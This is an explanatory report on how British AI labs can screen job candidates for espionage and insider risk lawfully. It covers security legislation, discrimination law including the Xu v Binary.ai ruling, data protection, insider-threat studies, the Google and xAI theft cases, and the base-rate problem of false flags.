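A lab that is unsure about an overseas partner can ask the government's End-User Advisory Service whether it has concerns about the organisation or person. In 2025 the service completed 9,827 enquiries and sent 1,085 letters raising concerns, roughly one for every nine enquiries. The service is for exports, so it does not replace screening job applicants, but a lab could use it before sharing software with a foreign university.

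In the summer of 2025, the government finished a review of whether export controls were keeping up with emerging technologies. It concluded that the system was "agile and effective", and recommended closer coordination with other countries and more guidance for exporters. It did not propose a new control on AI models in its published conclusions. If a researcher already in Britain learns how a lab trains its models and later joins a competitor abroad, the lab may have to rely mainly on its contracts and the law on trade secrets.

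### Offences under the National Security Act 2023

The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain, copy or disclose a trade secret without authorisation, either on behalf of a foreign power or intending to benefit one. The person must know that they lack authorisation, or have enough information that they reasonably should. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

The Act defines a trade secret as information that experts in the field do not generally know, that would lose value if they did, and that its owner could reasonably be expected to protect. Unpublished model weights and a lab's private training methods would probably qualify. An engineer who copied them for a foreign government could commit the offence, but one who sold them to a competitor with no state involvement probably would not. The lab would then depend on other laws, including those on confidentiality and computer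 misuse.

Helping a foreign intelligence service is a separate offence, also with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A person commits it by doing anything intended to give material help to the service's activities in the UK, or to its activities elsewhere that harm the UK's safety or interests. A person who doesn't intend to help also commits the offence if it is reasonably possible that their conduct will give such help and they ought to realise this from what they know.

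Accepting money or another benefit from a foreign intelligence service can be an offence too, under a similar test of what the person ought to know. The Act may deter some people and gives the police grounds to intervene, but it doesn't require anyone to check a researcher before a lab hires them.

### The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme

The Act also created the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened in July 2025. People who act in the UK on the instructions of a foreign state must register some of that work with the government. The official guidance, *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, divides the scheme into two tiers:

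| | Political influence tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| Which states | Any foreign power | Those the government has specified |
| What people must register | Attempts to influence British politics | Any activity the scheme defines as relevant, which can include research |
| Maximum sentence for failing to register | Two years | Five years |

The Independent reported these sentences and said that the enhanced tier covers any activity, not just political work. In March, DLA Piper (2026) reported that the government was considering adding selected Chinese state-linked bodies to the tier, but not China as a whole. In June 2026 the tier still applied only to Russia and Iran.

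An employer can search the public register for a candidate's name, but is unlikely to learn much. The register lists political influence work, so a search might show that someone had lobbied MPs for a foreign government. The government does not publish other work registered under the enhanced tier. If Iran directed a researcher to take a job at a British lab and the researcher registered, the lab could not find the entry. Someone who intended to steal the lab's work would be unlikely to register.

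Adding a Chinese body to the enhanced tier would help only in some cases. People must register when a specified state or body directs their activity, and a grant with no instructions may not meet that test. Many researchers with ordinary foreign funding would therefore stay off the register, and a lab would still have to ask them about their funding.

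## Deciding on a candidate lawfully, and what follows the decision

Most checks, such as whether a candidate holds a degree, need no interpretation. An employer must use judgement when a result is bad, missing or ambiguous, and its decision must comply with discrimination and data protection law. NPSA advises employers to agree their criteria beforehand, including the kinds of unspent conviction that would probably rule someone out of a given post.

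### Weighing an adverse result

The BPSS lists ten possible causes for concern, which an organisation should consider separately and in combination:

- involvement in illegal activities
- false or unsupported claims in the application
- qualifications that the candidate cannot substantiate
- undeclared convictions, particularly if another source reveals them
- conflicts of interest from a second job
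- unexplained gaps in employment
- negative, false or unanswered references
- doubtful or missing documents
- evasiveness
- dismissal from an earlier job.

The standard does not weight these or set a pass mark. Some can arise through no fault of the candidate, as when a former employer ignores a reference request. A false claim or an evasive answer is more serious because it is evidence of dishonesty towards the new employer.

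The list has little to do with foreign interference. A second job abroad could count as a conflict of interest, but a foreign grant would raise a concern only if the candidate lied or was evasive about it. An employer that asks about research funding therefore has to set its own criteria for judging the answers.

A conviction does not automatically rule out a candidate. The UK Government tells organisations to consider how serious the offence was, its background, how long ago it happened and whether it is part of a pattern. They should also consider how relevant it is to the post, how it affects the person's ability to do the job, and any damage to reputation. NPSA adds the applicant's age at the time, their conduct since and their explanation. A recent conviction for hacking a former employer would matter a great deal for a systems administrator, but a driving offence probably would not.

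The BPSS recommends giving candidates an early opportunity to explain a conviction or discrepancy and provide evidence. An employer that skips this step may reject someone because of a clerical error or a mistranslated foreign record.

If a concern remains, or the organisation cannot complete a check, it can refuse the candidate or hire them and manage the risk. It might give someone with an old fraud conviction a post with no control over payments. But it must refuse a candidate who lacks the right to work.

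In many organisations the business manager makes the final decision. That manager also wants to fill the vacancy, so NPSA recommends involving security and HR in complex cases, and a lawyer where the legal questions are difficult. The employer should record its reasons whether it hires or rejects the candidate. Under the BPSS, it must also tell a rejected candidate the outcome, although the standard does not require it to give reasons.

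### Starting work while overseas checks are pending

In urgent cases, NPSA allows an employer to give a recruit temporary, managed access while the employer carries out fuller checks in the country where the recruit lived most recently. Full employment depends on satisfactory results.

The researcher who spent 17 months in Singapore could start this way, working on published data in an open area of the office. The arrangement needs an end date, but NPSA does not specify one. Without one, colleagues may gradually give the newcomer more access until the temporary limits no longer restrict them. The employer could set the limit at three months, the period the BPSS recommends for completing outstanding checks on people who have passed screening before.

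Sometimes the employer cannot get the record because the foreign police will not issue a certificate for a private job. It may then have to turn the applicant down, or it can hire them with security measures that reflect the missing information. NPSA says an uncompleted check should not reflect on the applicant's honesty or integrity. The employer should therefore record that it could not obtain enough assurance. If it records that the applicant "failed screening", a manager who reads the file two years later may assume misconduct.

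That wording protects the applicant's reputation, but they still lose the job. Most applicants who lose a job this way will be foreign, which raises a question of discrimination.

### How the Equality Act treats nationality

The *Equality Act 2010*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. An employer that rejects someone for being a Chinese citizen therefore discriminates by race, just as it would by rejecting a British citizen for having Chinese parents.

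This is direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. An employer cannot ordinarily justify it, even with good motives, because the Act allows a general defence of justification only for age. The few narrow exceptions include jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular race or nationality, and distinctions that legislation requires.

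A rule that applies to everyone can be indirectly discriminatory if it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. *Indirect race discrimination by paying overseas staff on visas more*, a case note by the law firm Blake Morgan, explains that an employer can justify such a rule if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A requirement for five years' residence in Britain would exclude far more foreign than British applicants, so the employer would have to show why it needed five years and why a milder rule would not work.

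Employers can win these arguments. *Kapenova v Department of Health*, a report in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, describes how an entry criterion for a training programme for new doctors disadvantaged some nationalities. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that the criterion was reasonably necessary and proportionate.

But they need evidence. A care company, Cedar Hope, lost a discrimination claim after paying workers on Skilled Worker visas more than domestic staff to meet immigration rules. According to Bevan Brittan's *When immigration legal compliance isn't enough*, the company could not show that it had considered less discriminatory alternatives or that it could not feasibly raise domestic staff's pay. A lab that imposes a residence rule should therefore record the alternatives it considered before anyone challenges the rule.

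Right-to-work checks can also lead to discrimination claims. An employer that checks only people with foreign names or accents treats them less favourably because of race, so it must check everyone, including applicants it believes to be British. The Home Office has a separate code on avoiding discrimination in these checks. Vialto Partners' *Immigration compliance is not a discrimination defense* recommends a single policy for all workers and candidates. An employer can still refuse anyone who has no permission to do the job.

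Mistakes can be expensive, because the law does not cap compensation for discrimination. In November 2026, Business Quarter's *Discrimination ruling exposes recruitment process failures* (2026) reported that a tribunal had ordered an NHS trust to pay a surgeon more than £101,000 after finding direct and indirect race discrimination in the trust's recruitment for a senior management post.

### The national security exception

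Section 192 of the Act, one of the general exceptions in Part 14, allows anything done "for the purpose of safeguarding national security" if it is proportionate to that purpose. It applies to any "person", so a private company can rely on it as well as the government. The company has to show both that it acted for that purpose and that its action was proportionate.

Protecting a company's profits would not meet this test. A lab could argue that the theft of its model weights by a foreign state would threaten the country as well as the business. It would then have to explain why it needed to refuse the person a job rather than just limit their access. The official explanatory note, *Section 192*, gives the example of denying people of a particular nationality access to sensitive information to guard against terrorist attacks, which is a much narrower measure than denying them all employment.

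A government employer may be able to defend itself with evidence that the claimant never sees. In *Home Office v Shah* (2025), an immigration officer lost his job after the government withdrew his security clearance. He alleged sex discrimination, and the Home Office cited national security reasons that it did not share with him. The tribunal used a closed procedure, with special advocates to represent his interests. It later ruled that he should receive a summary of the Home Office's defence, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was wrong. A private lab would usually have to prove its case with evidence that the candidate can see and challenge.

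### Xu v Binary.ai

In *Xu v Binary.ai*, the Employment Tribunal considered a nationality claim against a British AI start-up with five employees. The company used AI to find backdoors, which are hidden ways for an attacker to get into software. In September 2023, it had a contract with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, that required employees to pass security checks (McCulloch, 2025, *AI company did not racially discriminate against Chinese candidate, rules tribunal*).

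That month the founder, James Patrick-Evans, advertised for a lead AI researcher on a salary of up to £220,000. Tianlin Xu, a Chinese scientist, applied. Xu's work in mathematics and machine learning impressed Patrick-Evans, although it was not directly relevant to the post.

Patrick-Evans asked a national security contact about hiring a Chinese national. The contact replied that they could no longer fund Chinese nationals for national security work, regardless of how long the person had lived in the country, and strongly advised against hiring one. NTD's *Rejecting Chinese From Security Jobs Not Racist, UK Tribunal Rules* (2025) quotes the reply from the tribunal's decision.

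The company's preferred candidate had not yet accepted, so Patrick-Evans kept Xu's application open and wrote in October that Xu was an extremely strong candidate. The other candidate then signed a contract. On 28 October Patrick-Evans emailed Xu to say that the company would not proceed "on the sole basis of your nationality", adding that it was too small to set up the separation and security controls it would need.

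Xu claimed direct and indirect race discrimination and argued that security clearance was a pretext. Employment Judge Baty heard the case from 19 to 21 February 2025 and dismissed both claims in a formal judgment (Employment Tribunal, 2025). The tribunal's full decision followed on 17 June.

Baty accepted that the email, read alone, looked like an admission of direct discrimination, but found two other explanations in the evidence.

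The company had found a better candidate, who was British, had relevant experience and had previously held a security clearance. Xu wanted a higher salary, and conceded under cross-examination that the other candidate was at least as good. Patrick-Evans had also looked at Xu's social media account and come to doubt some of Xu's abilities. Baty found that the email left all this out to "let her down gently".

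Judge Baty also distinguished nationality from the inability to get a clearance, writing that "the reason is not nationality per se." As a Chinese national, Xu could not get one, but Russian, Iranian and North Korean nationals would face the same obstacle.

Press reports disagree on which explanation decided the case. McCulloch reports that the application ended because a better candidate accepted the job. Osborne-Crowley (2025), in *Chinese National's Job Rejection Tied To Security Clearance*, presents the clearance as the deciding factor, as does The Guardian's *UK firm not racist for rejecting Chinese applicant over security concerns* (2025). If Xu lost because someone better took the job, other employers can infer much less from the ruling about whether they may exclude Chinese applicants.

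These reports focus on direct discrimination and don't give a separate reason why the indirect claim failed. A clearance requirement clearly disadvantages Chinese nationals, but a company has a strong justification for it if its defence customer insists on it. Xu also conceded that mentioning the clearance in the advertisement would have prevented the application.

### Is the reasoning on clearance sound?

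The distinction between nationality and clearance is open to challenge. The defence contact ruled out Chinese nationals as a group, without considering Xu individually. Adding three more nationalities does not obviously weaken the challenge, since a landlord who refused tenants from four countries would still be discriminating by nationality.

A 1990 decision of the House of Lords supports this objection. A council let people of pensionable age swim for free, which then meant women from 60 and men from 65. The Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, because the apparently neutral rule depended on a criterion that itself treated men and women differently.

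A later case favours Binary.ai. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that employers who had exploited two migrant workers' insecure immigration status had not discriminated against them on grounds of nationality, because many foreign nationals have secure status. Similarly, many foreign nationals can get a security clearance and some British citizens cannot. But under the defence contact's email, no Chinese national could qualify, so the comparison is imperfect. A higher court could reasonably decide the point either way.

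None has done so in this case, as far as public records show. The official page, Employment Tribunal's *Ms T Xu v Binary.ai Ltd and J Patrick-Evans* (2025), showed no update after June 2025 when an archive copied it in February 2026. Appeals appear elsewhere, but the ordinary deadline for lodging one, normally 42 days after a party receives the written reasons, had passed by the end of July 2025. The ruling comes from a tribunal of first instance, so other tribunals do not have to follow it.

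### What the ruling offers a lab that needs no clearances

It offers very little. Binary.ai had a defence contract, a clearance requirement, written advice from an official and a stronger candidate. A lab that makes a general-purpose chatbot may have none of these. If such a lab rejected a Chinese researcher because of a general worry about espionage, it could not say that the real reason was a clearance requirement.

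The likely legal position depends on how the lab frames its rule:

| The lab's rule | Likely treatment | What the lab would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese nationals | Direct discrimination | That a narrow exception applies, such as national security |
| Staff on a defence contract must hold the clearance it requires | Indirect discrimination, on the reasoning in *Xu* | That the requirement is proportionate |
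| Five years' residence in Britain | Indirect discrimination | Why it needs five years and why milder rules would fail |
| Every candidate must disclose recent research funding | Probably lawful, even if some nationalities have more to disclose | That the answers matter for the post |

Direct discrimination law does not let an employer judge an individual by the average for their nationality, even if some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad and nationality therefore gives a lab some information about average risk. A nationality ban would also support the complaint that research security stigmatises Chinese scholars, and it would miss a British researcher paid by a foreign state.

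The lab's legal position is much stronger when it acts on what a particular person did. It can reject a candidate who lied about a funder or refused to say who controlled a previous project, provided it would treat a candidate of any other nationality the same way. It should also give the true reason for the rejection. Patrick-Evans's email to Xu, which he meant kindly, became her main evidence.

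An American lab cannot apply its domestic hiring policy unchanged in London. In the United States, the Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits employers with more than three staff from rejecting people because of their citizenship status, but it protects only American citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. A Chinese engineer on a temporary work visa cannot use that provision but could bring a nationality claim in Britain. American employers can restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but they cannot use export controls as a general justification. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle allegations that its export compliance process had led it to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

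### What an employer may collect and keep

To use criminal records, an employer needs a lawful basis, as it does for any personal data, and, unless it acts under official authority, it must also meet a specific condition in the Data Protection Act 2018. Consent is one such condition, but it must be freely given, and a candidate who would lose the job by refusing has little freedom to refuse. A lab should therefore take legal advice on which condition fits before it requests criminal record certificates from everyone. It should also wait until it has made a conditional offer, so that it does not collect the records of candidates it rejects for other reasons.

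Social media searches are riskier because the employer cannot control what it will find. A profile may reveal a candidate's religion, politics, health or sexuality, and a rejected candidate may suspect that the employer acted on it. NPSA's *Use of the internet in pre-employment screening* (2015) recommends limits that remain useful, although the data protection law it cites is out of date:

- Decide which posts need a search, and tell applicants early.
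- Look for specific, relevant information in the same way for every applicant.
- Use only public material, without asking for passwords or sending friend requests.
- Search once, and do not keep watching the profile.

NPSA also warns that some people have little or no online presence for legitimate reasons. If a search raises a concern, the employer should discuss it at interview and not decide on the basis of the search alone. The employer can reduce the risk further by having someone who isn't involved in the hiring decision run the search and pass on only relevant findings. At Binary.ai, the founder who made the decision also looked at the candidate's account.

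A dispute over an online search can last for years. Backhouse Jones' *Case law update* (2026) describes a Christian social worker, Mr F Ngole, who applied to a mental health charity in 2022 and received an offer subject to references. The charity struggled to get satisfactory references, searched online and found media coverage of an earlier legal dispute. Ngole claimed discrimination over religion or belief, and in 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned parts of the original decision.

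The law sets no single retention period for screening records. Right-to-work evidence has its own fixed period, but an employer should keep other material only as long as it has a reason to. Once it has decided to hire someone, it may need to keep only a note of the result and date of a criminal record check, although the BPSS requires organisations to keep a copy of the certificate in line with their retention policy. An employer can reasonably keep its reasons for rejecting a candidate until the deadline for a tribunal claim has passed.

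Candidates can ask for copies of the personal data an employer holds about them, including emails that discuss them. Confidential references are exempt, but a manager's remark about someone's nationality generally is not.

### After the person starts work

The government can withdraw a security clearance, as it did with the immigration officer in the *Shah* case, but a BPSS pass has no expiry date and nobody can withdraw it. An employer with new concerns about someone who passed therefore has to rely on its own rules, the employment contract and employment law.

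The BPSS requires organisations to tell staff to declare changes in their circumstances, such as a conviction. If someone else raises a concern about a member of staff, the organisation must tell its security team and reduce the risk, for example by restricting the person's access, moving them to other work or starting an investigation. A private employer should write the power to take these steps into its contracts and policies, because copying the BPSS does not create it.

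Any further screening on a transfer or promotion must be reasonable and proportionate, and NPSA says an employer should not use it as part of an investigation or disciplinary procedure. If a manager suspects an engineer of copying files, the employer should investigate the copying openly under its disciplinary rules rather than run a fresh credit check. For contractors who return for another job, NPSA recommends anything from a few questions about changed circumstances to a complete repeat of the screening, depending on how long they have been away.

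It is also harder to dismiss an employee than to reject a candidate. The qualifying period for protection against ordinary unfair dismissal is due to fall from two years to six months in January 2027, which gives employers another reason to finish their checks early. The Equality Act applies from the first day, so a lab that reviewed only its Chinese employees after a spying case could face the same claims as one that refused to hire Chinese candidates.

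Suppose a lab hired a researcher in 2024 and learned from MI5's alert in September 2026 that one of the researcher's papers acknowledged CGTRI funding. The original screening result would still stand. The lab could restrict the researcher's access to the most sensitive files while it asked about the funding and checked the answers. As with a job candidate, the acknowledgement alone would be a weak reason to act against the researcher, but a lie about continuing contact would be a much stronger one.

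## How many insiders pre-employment checks can catch

An employer can follow all these rules and still hire someone who later steals from it. Most of the insiders researchers have studied appear to have formed their intent to do harm after joining, and a check before hiring can find only what already exists. The number that screening can catch therefore depends on how many people join intending harm, and how many of those have left a trace in records the employer can see.

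### When British insiders turned

The main British evidence is the Insider Data Collection Study, which covers 120 cases and was published in 2013 by NPSA under its old name, CPNI. According to *Reducing Insider Risk*, also by CPNI, it reviewed insider acts from the UK and overseas to understand how they happened and what could have prevented them.

NPSA still quotes the main result in its ten-step plan for employers. In 76% of cases, the insider acted on their own initiative after seeing an opportunity to exploit the access that came with the job. Only 6%, about seven people out of 120, were deliberate infiltrators who sought the job to commit the act. The other 18%, about 22 people, would include employees whom an outsider recruited or pressured after they joined.

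NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) words the finding differently, attributing three-quarters of the insider acts to employees who had no malicious intent when they joined and whose loyalties changed later. Not all of the other quarter joined to do harm, since the study's figure for infiltration is 6%. Many of the insiders had worked for their organisation for some years before they acted.

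The same guide lists five weaknesses that may make an organisation more vulnerable: inadequate pre-employment screening, inadequate security after hiring, poor management, ineffective grievance procedures and a weak security culture. These probably occur together, because an employer that checks references poorly may also supervise staff poorly. This makes it hard to tell how many of the acts better screening would have prevented.

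The study is old, but NPSA has not replaced it. NPSA's online training, updated in November 2025, still draws on the study, and *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a policing magazine, cites the same 6%. The cases come from before fully remote hiring became common. North Korean IT workers are infiltrators by definition, so infiltrators could make up a higher share of insiders today at companies that hire remotely.

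### Spies and thieves in American studies

Researchers at PERSEREC, a US defence research centre, found a similar pattern among people who took material from the Department of Defense. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) extended a long-running study of espionage to cover anyone who deliberately removed the department's material without permission, whether or not it was classified. The researchers identified 83 people who were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017.

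Nine of the 83 had sought a particular job or career so they could take material, and the researchers found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74. The figure of nine may overstate how many had this plan when they were hired, because the category includes people who turned down promotions to keep their access. Forty-seven people offered material to an unauthorised recipient, and unauthorised recipients approached 24. The two groups can overlap.

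Many of these people had passed much stricter checks than the BPSS. Of the 70 whose clearance status was known, 53 held a security clearance when they began taking material, 28 of them at Top Secret level. A clearance therefore cannot guarantee later conduct, but these figures don't prove that vetting is useless, since people usually need a clearance to get near secrets worth stealing. CPNI's *Insider misuse of IT systems* (2013) describes the British case of Daniel Houghton, who worked for MI6 from 2007 to 2009. He used legitimate access to download more than 7,000 top secret files and meant to sell them to the Dutch security services, who tipped off MI6.

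The American results also cast doubt on financial checks. Money was the most common motive, for 40 of the 83, but only 21 had shown any behaviour that matched the government's financial warning signs. Jaros and colleagues concluded that the motive was mostly greed rather than debt. BS 7858 requires a search for court judgments or bankruptcy, which would reveal debt but would not identify people motivated by greed.

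Many of the useful warnings appeared at work, years too late for a recruiter to see them. Twenty people had suffered a professional setback, such as a demotion, that contributed to their decision. In 32 cases someone noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Twenty-one people had talked about what they were doing to someone who was not an accomplice or a handler.

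*Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), a Carnegie Mellon University study, covers the insider thefts that most resemble the risk to an AI lab. It examines 29 cases, from a database of more than 700, in which an insider used IT to steal intellectual property from an organisation in the United States for a beneficiary abroad. It excludes thefts of classified and export-controlled information. Scientists and engineers carried out 21 of the 29 thefts, and 25 of the insiders were full-time employees.

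In 26 cases the insider planned the theft in advance, but did not necessarily take the job in order to steal. Most of these insiders acted shortly before resigning or moving to another post. A foreign organisation made the first contact in 6 cases and the insider did in 11. In the other 12 the two were in touch, but it is unclear who started it.

One of the cases shows how an honest employee can become an insider. A senior research engineer at a manufacturer accepted an invitation to lecture in the country where he was born. During the trip, a company there offered him consulting work. It paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets over more than five years, and he hid the payments by sending them to relatives. His employer found out by chance, when it interviewed someone who had worked for the other company. A check on the engineer's past would have found nothing, because the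 relationship began with the lecture invitation, which he received as an established expert.

| | CPNI study | Jaros and colleagues | Collins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 120 insider cases of several kinds | 83 people convicted of taking US defence material | 29 thefts from US organisations for foreign beneficiaries |
| Sought the job or post with intent | 6% | 9 people (11%) | No figure |
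| How it began | 76% on the insider's own initiative | 47 volunteered; recipients approached 24 | Insider made contact in 11 cases, foreign organisation in 6; unclear in 12 |

In 22 of the 29 Carnegie Mellon cases, the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth. The researchers had selected only thefts that benefited someone abroad, which makes such a connection much more likely. The figure also doesn't measure the proportion of foreign-born engineers who steal, so it isn't a sound reason for an employer to avoid them. In the defence study, where the beneficiary could be anyone, 40 of the 57 people whose origins were known were born in the United States.

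### The insiders nobody found

All three studies count only insiders who were discovered. Jaros and colleagues included only cases with a conviction or guilty plea and relied on public sources, which often omit details to protect investigative methods. The Carnegie Mellon database draws on court documents, government press releases and news reports, so it would miss a thief whom a company quietly dismissed to avoid publicity.

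This probably makes infiltration look rarer than it is. Paul Martin, a former head of CPNI, said at a 2025 debate organised by CREST, a British centre for security research, that an insider with help from a foreign intelligence service will have very good tradecraft. Some spies have worked inside the CIA, FBI, MI5 and MI6 for decades before anyone caught them. In the defence study, 28 people had dealt with an undercover agent or informant. Undercover operations are most likely to catch amateurs who offer secrets to strangers.

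If employers discovered half of all ordinary insiders but only one in five infiltrators, the 7 known infiltrators in the British study would represent 35 people and the other 113 insiders would represent 226. Infiltrators would then make up about 13% of the total instead of 6%. These discovery rates are invented, but even with a large difference between them, most insiders would still be people who turned after they joined.

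The studies also leave out the people whom screening stopped. Someone rejected for a false passport never becomes an insider, so doesn't enter the database. A low share of infiltrators among discovered insiders could mean that few people try to infiltrate, that screening works well, or that the successful ones are still hidden.

Better evidence may take a long time to produce. Martin said Coventry University's Protective Security Lab had spent a year and a half testing the hypothesis that nobody knows how to measure insider risk or the effectiveness of personnel security. He said the hypothesis was so far "holding up quite well". He still considered it an established fact that most insiders become a threat after they join, and thought employers should put most of their effort into the period after hiring.

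Rosalind Searle, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow who spoke at the same event, described research that complicates this view. Some people show several warning signs when they start, and the organisation ignores them. In one high-security organisation, colleagues dealt with a difficult employee by joking that he was "007". The joke gave him an identity that finally made him fit in, but it also unintentionally encouraged him to become a serious insider threat. Changes of manager made the problem harder to notice. Screening might have picked up the early signs in a case like this, but his colleagues' behaviour after he joined also contributed to the threat.

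### Two engineers at AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI company follows the same pattern. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models, and over about a year he uploaded more than 1,000 of them to a personal account. He copied the files' contents into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

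| | Linwei Ding, Google | Xuechen Li, xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 2019 | 2024 |
| Copied files | May 2022 to spring 2023 | July 2025, according to xAI |
| Employer became suspicious | December 2023 | August 2025 |
| Legal action | Arrested in March 2024; convicted on 29 January 2026 | xAI sued in August 2025 |

In June 2022, a few weeks after the copying began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. Google noticed further uploads in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his company, and it then found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google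 building while Ding was in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

The four British checks would probably not have identified Ding as a risk if Google had applied them in 2019. He was working under his own name, and the prosecution did not depend on a forged document, an invented job or an earlier conviction. The identity and right-to-work checks would have confirmed who he was and that he could take the job. The employment check would have covered the years before 2019, and the criminal record check could not have shown a crime committed three years later. His known dealings with the Chinese start-up also dated from 2022, so he could probably have honestly answered "no" if asked about outside interests.

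The same question would have been much more useful in the summer of 2022, when an honest answer would have revealed the job offer. Ding might have lied, but Google could then have compared his false statement with his travel and public appearances. Nineteen months passed between the first uploads and Google's discovery, enough time for at least one annual declaration.

The case of Xuechen Li, an engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, involves a rival company in the same country. According to xAI's complaint, Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files to a personal device in July 2025, a few days before he resigned. The company says that it discovered the copying in August when it reviewed its logs, and that Li admitted taking files when it confronted him. These are xAI's claims in a civil case, and they don't establish that OpenAI received or used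 anything.

If the claims are right, the four checks would have been no more useful than in Ding's case. Li was an engineer with genuine qualifications, and the opportunity that allegedly tempted him arose more than a year after xAI hired him. Questions about foreign funding would also have been irrelevant. The alleged theft fits a pattern CPNI described in 2013, in which staff take intellectual property just before they move to a competitor. An employer can check for this by reviewing the recent downloads of anyone who resigns.

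Both of these cases came to light because a company searched its logs and went to the authorities or a court. Two such cases are not a representative sample, and they cannot be used to estimate how many infiltrators AI companies have hired without noticing.

### Why most warnings will be false

Insiders who do arrive intending harm are also hard to screen for because they are so rare. NCSC's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders* calls malicious insider activity "relatively rare", though its impact can be severe. When so few people intend harm, wrongly flagging even a small share of everyone else produces far more false warnings than true ones.

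Take a lab that hires 1,000 people, of whom 2 intend harm on arrival. Suppose its checks flag 10% of the people who intend harm and 3% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The expected results are:

- True flags: 2 × 10% = 0.2
- False flags: 998 × 3% = 29.94, or about 30

Only about one in 151 people flagged is an infiltrator. A lab that hired 1,000 people a year would expect to find one infiltrator every five years and to flag about 150 harmless people over the same period.

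The table shows what happens if the checks improve.

| Infiltrators flagged | Others flagged | True flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.2 | 30 | 1 in 151 |
| 50% | 3% | 1 | 30 | 1 in 31 |
| 100% | 3% | 2 | 30 | 1 in 16 |
| 50% | 0.3% | 1 | 3 | 1 in 4 |

Raising detection from 10% to 50% finds five times as many infiltrators but still flags the same 30 harmless people. Even if a check never missed an infiltrator, about 15 in 16 of the people it flagged would be harmless. Reducing false flags does much more to raise the chance that a flagged person is an infiltrator, and an employer can do that by asking for an explanation before drawing conclusions.

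The false-flag rate may also be higher than 3%. If a lab treated every reference that disagreed with the candidate's account as a warning, and such disagreements occurred at Reed's rate of 31%, it would flag about 309 harmless people in every 1,000 hires.

These figures are a reason not to reject flagged people automatically, but they are not a reason to stop screening. If the lab spends three hours on each of the 30 false flags, that takes 90 hours per 1,000 hires, which is very little compared with the harm from losing its most valuable files. If it rejects all 30 people, it loses good researchers and treats them unfairly.

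More intrusive tests have the same problem. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, considered whether the US Department of Defense should give psychological tests to all its applicants. They reviewed the published research and interviewed nine experts. They found solid evidence that some personality traits and mental health problems are related to insider attacks, but only a small minority of people with these characteristics ever commit one. Applicants are also likely to give misleading answers because they want the job.

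Baweja and colleagues concluded that testing everyone was not feasible. They recommended starting with the highest-risk posts, then examining a smaller group in more depth. In the example above, a second examination that cleared nine out of ten harmless people would reduce the false flags from 30 to 3. They also advised retesting employees when colleagues or managers report a concern, because a person's risk changes over time.

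The rarity of infiltrators also limits how many insiders screening can stop. If 6% of insiders are infiltrators, a check that catches a tenth of them stops 0.6% of all insiders. A check that catches half stops 3%, and a perfect one stops 6%. At the American figure of 11%, a perfect check would stop about one insider in nine. These estimates assume that discovered cases are typical and that screening has no effect on people who would become insiders after joining.

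The second assumption may be too pessimistic. An employer that rejects someone for lying about a dismissal may avoid hiring a future thief who had no plan to steal when applying. The evidence that past conduct matters is limited. *Insider Threats* (Schneier, 2005) discusses a US Secret Service study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, and a reader's comment quotes the study's finding that 30% of them had been arrested before. Arrests are fairly common among American men, so the figure means little without a comparison group. A basic British criminal record certificate would also leave out many of these arrests.

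### Deterrence, false identities and trust

Defenders of screening reply that counting caught infiltrators misses much of screening's value. NPSA says screening aims to deter people who want to harm the organisation from applying, detect those who do apply, and deny them the job. A spy who reads about the checks and applies elsewhere would not be counted.

NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* advises employers to tell applicants clearly that they will be thoroughly screened, so that anyone planning to infiltrate the organisation sees it as a "hard target". Martin made the same argument at the CREST event. If the warning deterred even one of the two infiltrators in the example, it would help the lab as much as raising detection to 50%, without any additional false flags.

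The evidence on whether checks deter insiders from applying is mostly expert judgement, because an employer can't count the people who decided not to apply. An employer could test for deterrence by describing its checks in a random half of its job advertisements and comparing how many applicants in each group made false claims. This would measure the effect on ordinary dishonesty, which may differ from the effect on spies. A foreign intelligence service can read the same advertisement and choose someone who will pass the checks, or approach an employee who already has. Stricter screening may also put off honest applicants, and Baweja and colleagues tell employers to weigh this before expanding their screening.

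There is better evidence that screening exposes false histories. Cifas' *The Insider Fraud Picture* (2018) reports that 40 people were recorded for concealing their employment record in 2017, up from 27 the year before. Concealed credit problems were more common. Professional Security's *Fighting fraud inside and outside* cites Cifas data showing that unsuccessful attempts to get a job by fraud rose 71% in 2013. These figures count only the lies that employers caught, and the rise could mean that more people lied or that employers checked more carefully. Most of these applicants probably wanted a job and had no plan to harm the employer.

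NPSA's training also describes a person who registered as a doctor in Britain in 1995 by claiming a medical degree from New Zealand, which nobody checked. They practised for more than two decades. In 2018 a court convicted them of fraud and theft from a patient with dementia, and it emerged that the degree did not exist. One enquiry to the university could have exposed the lie. An impostor with a stolen identity, like the one KnowBe4 hired, is harder to catch.

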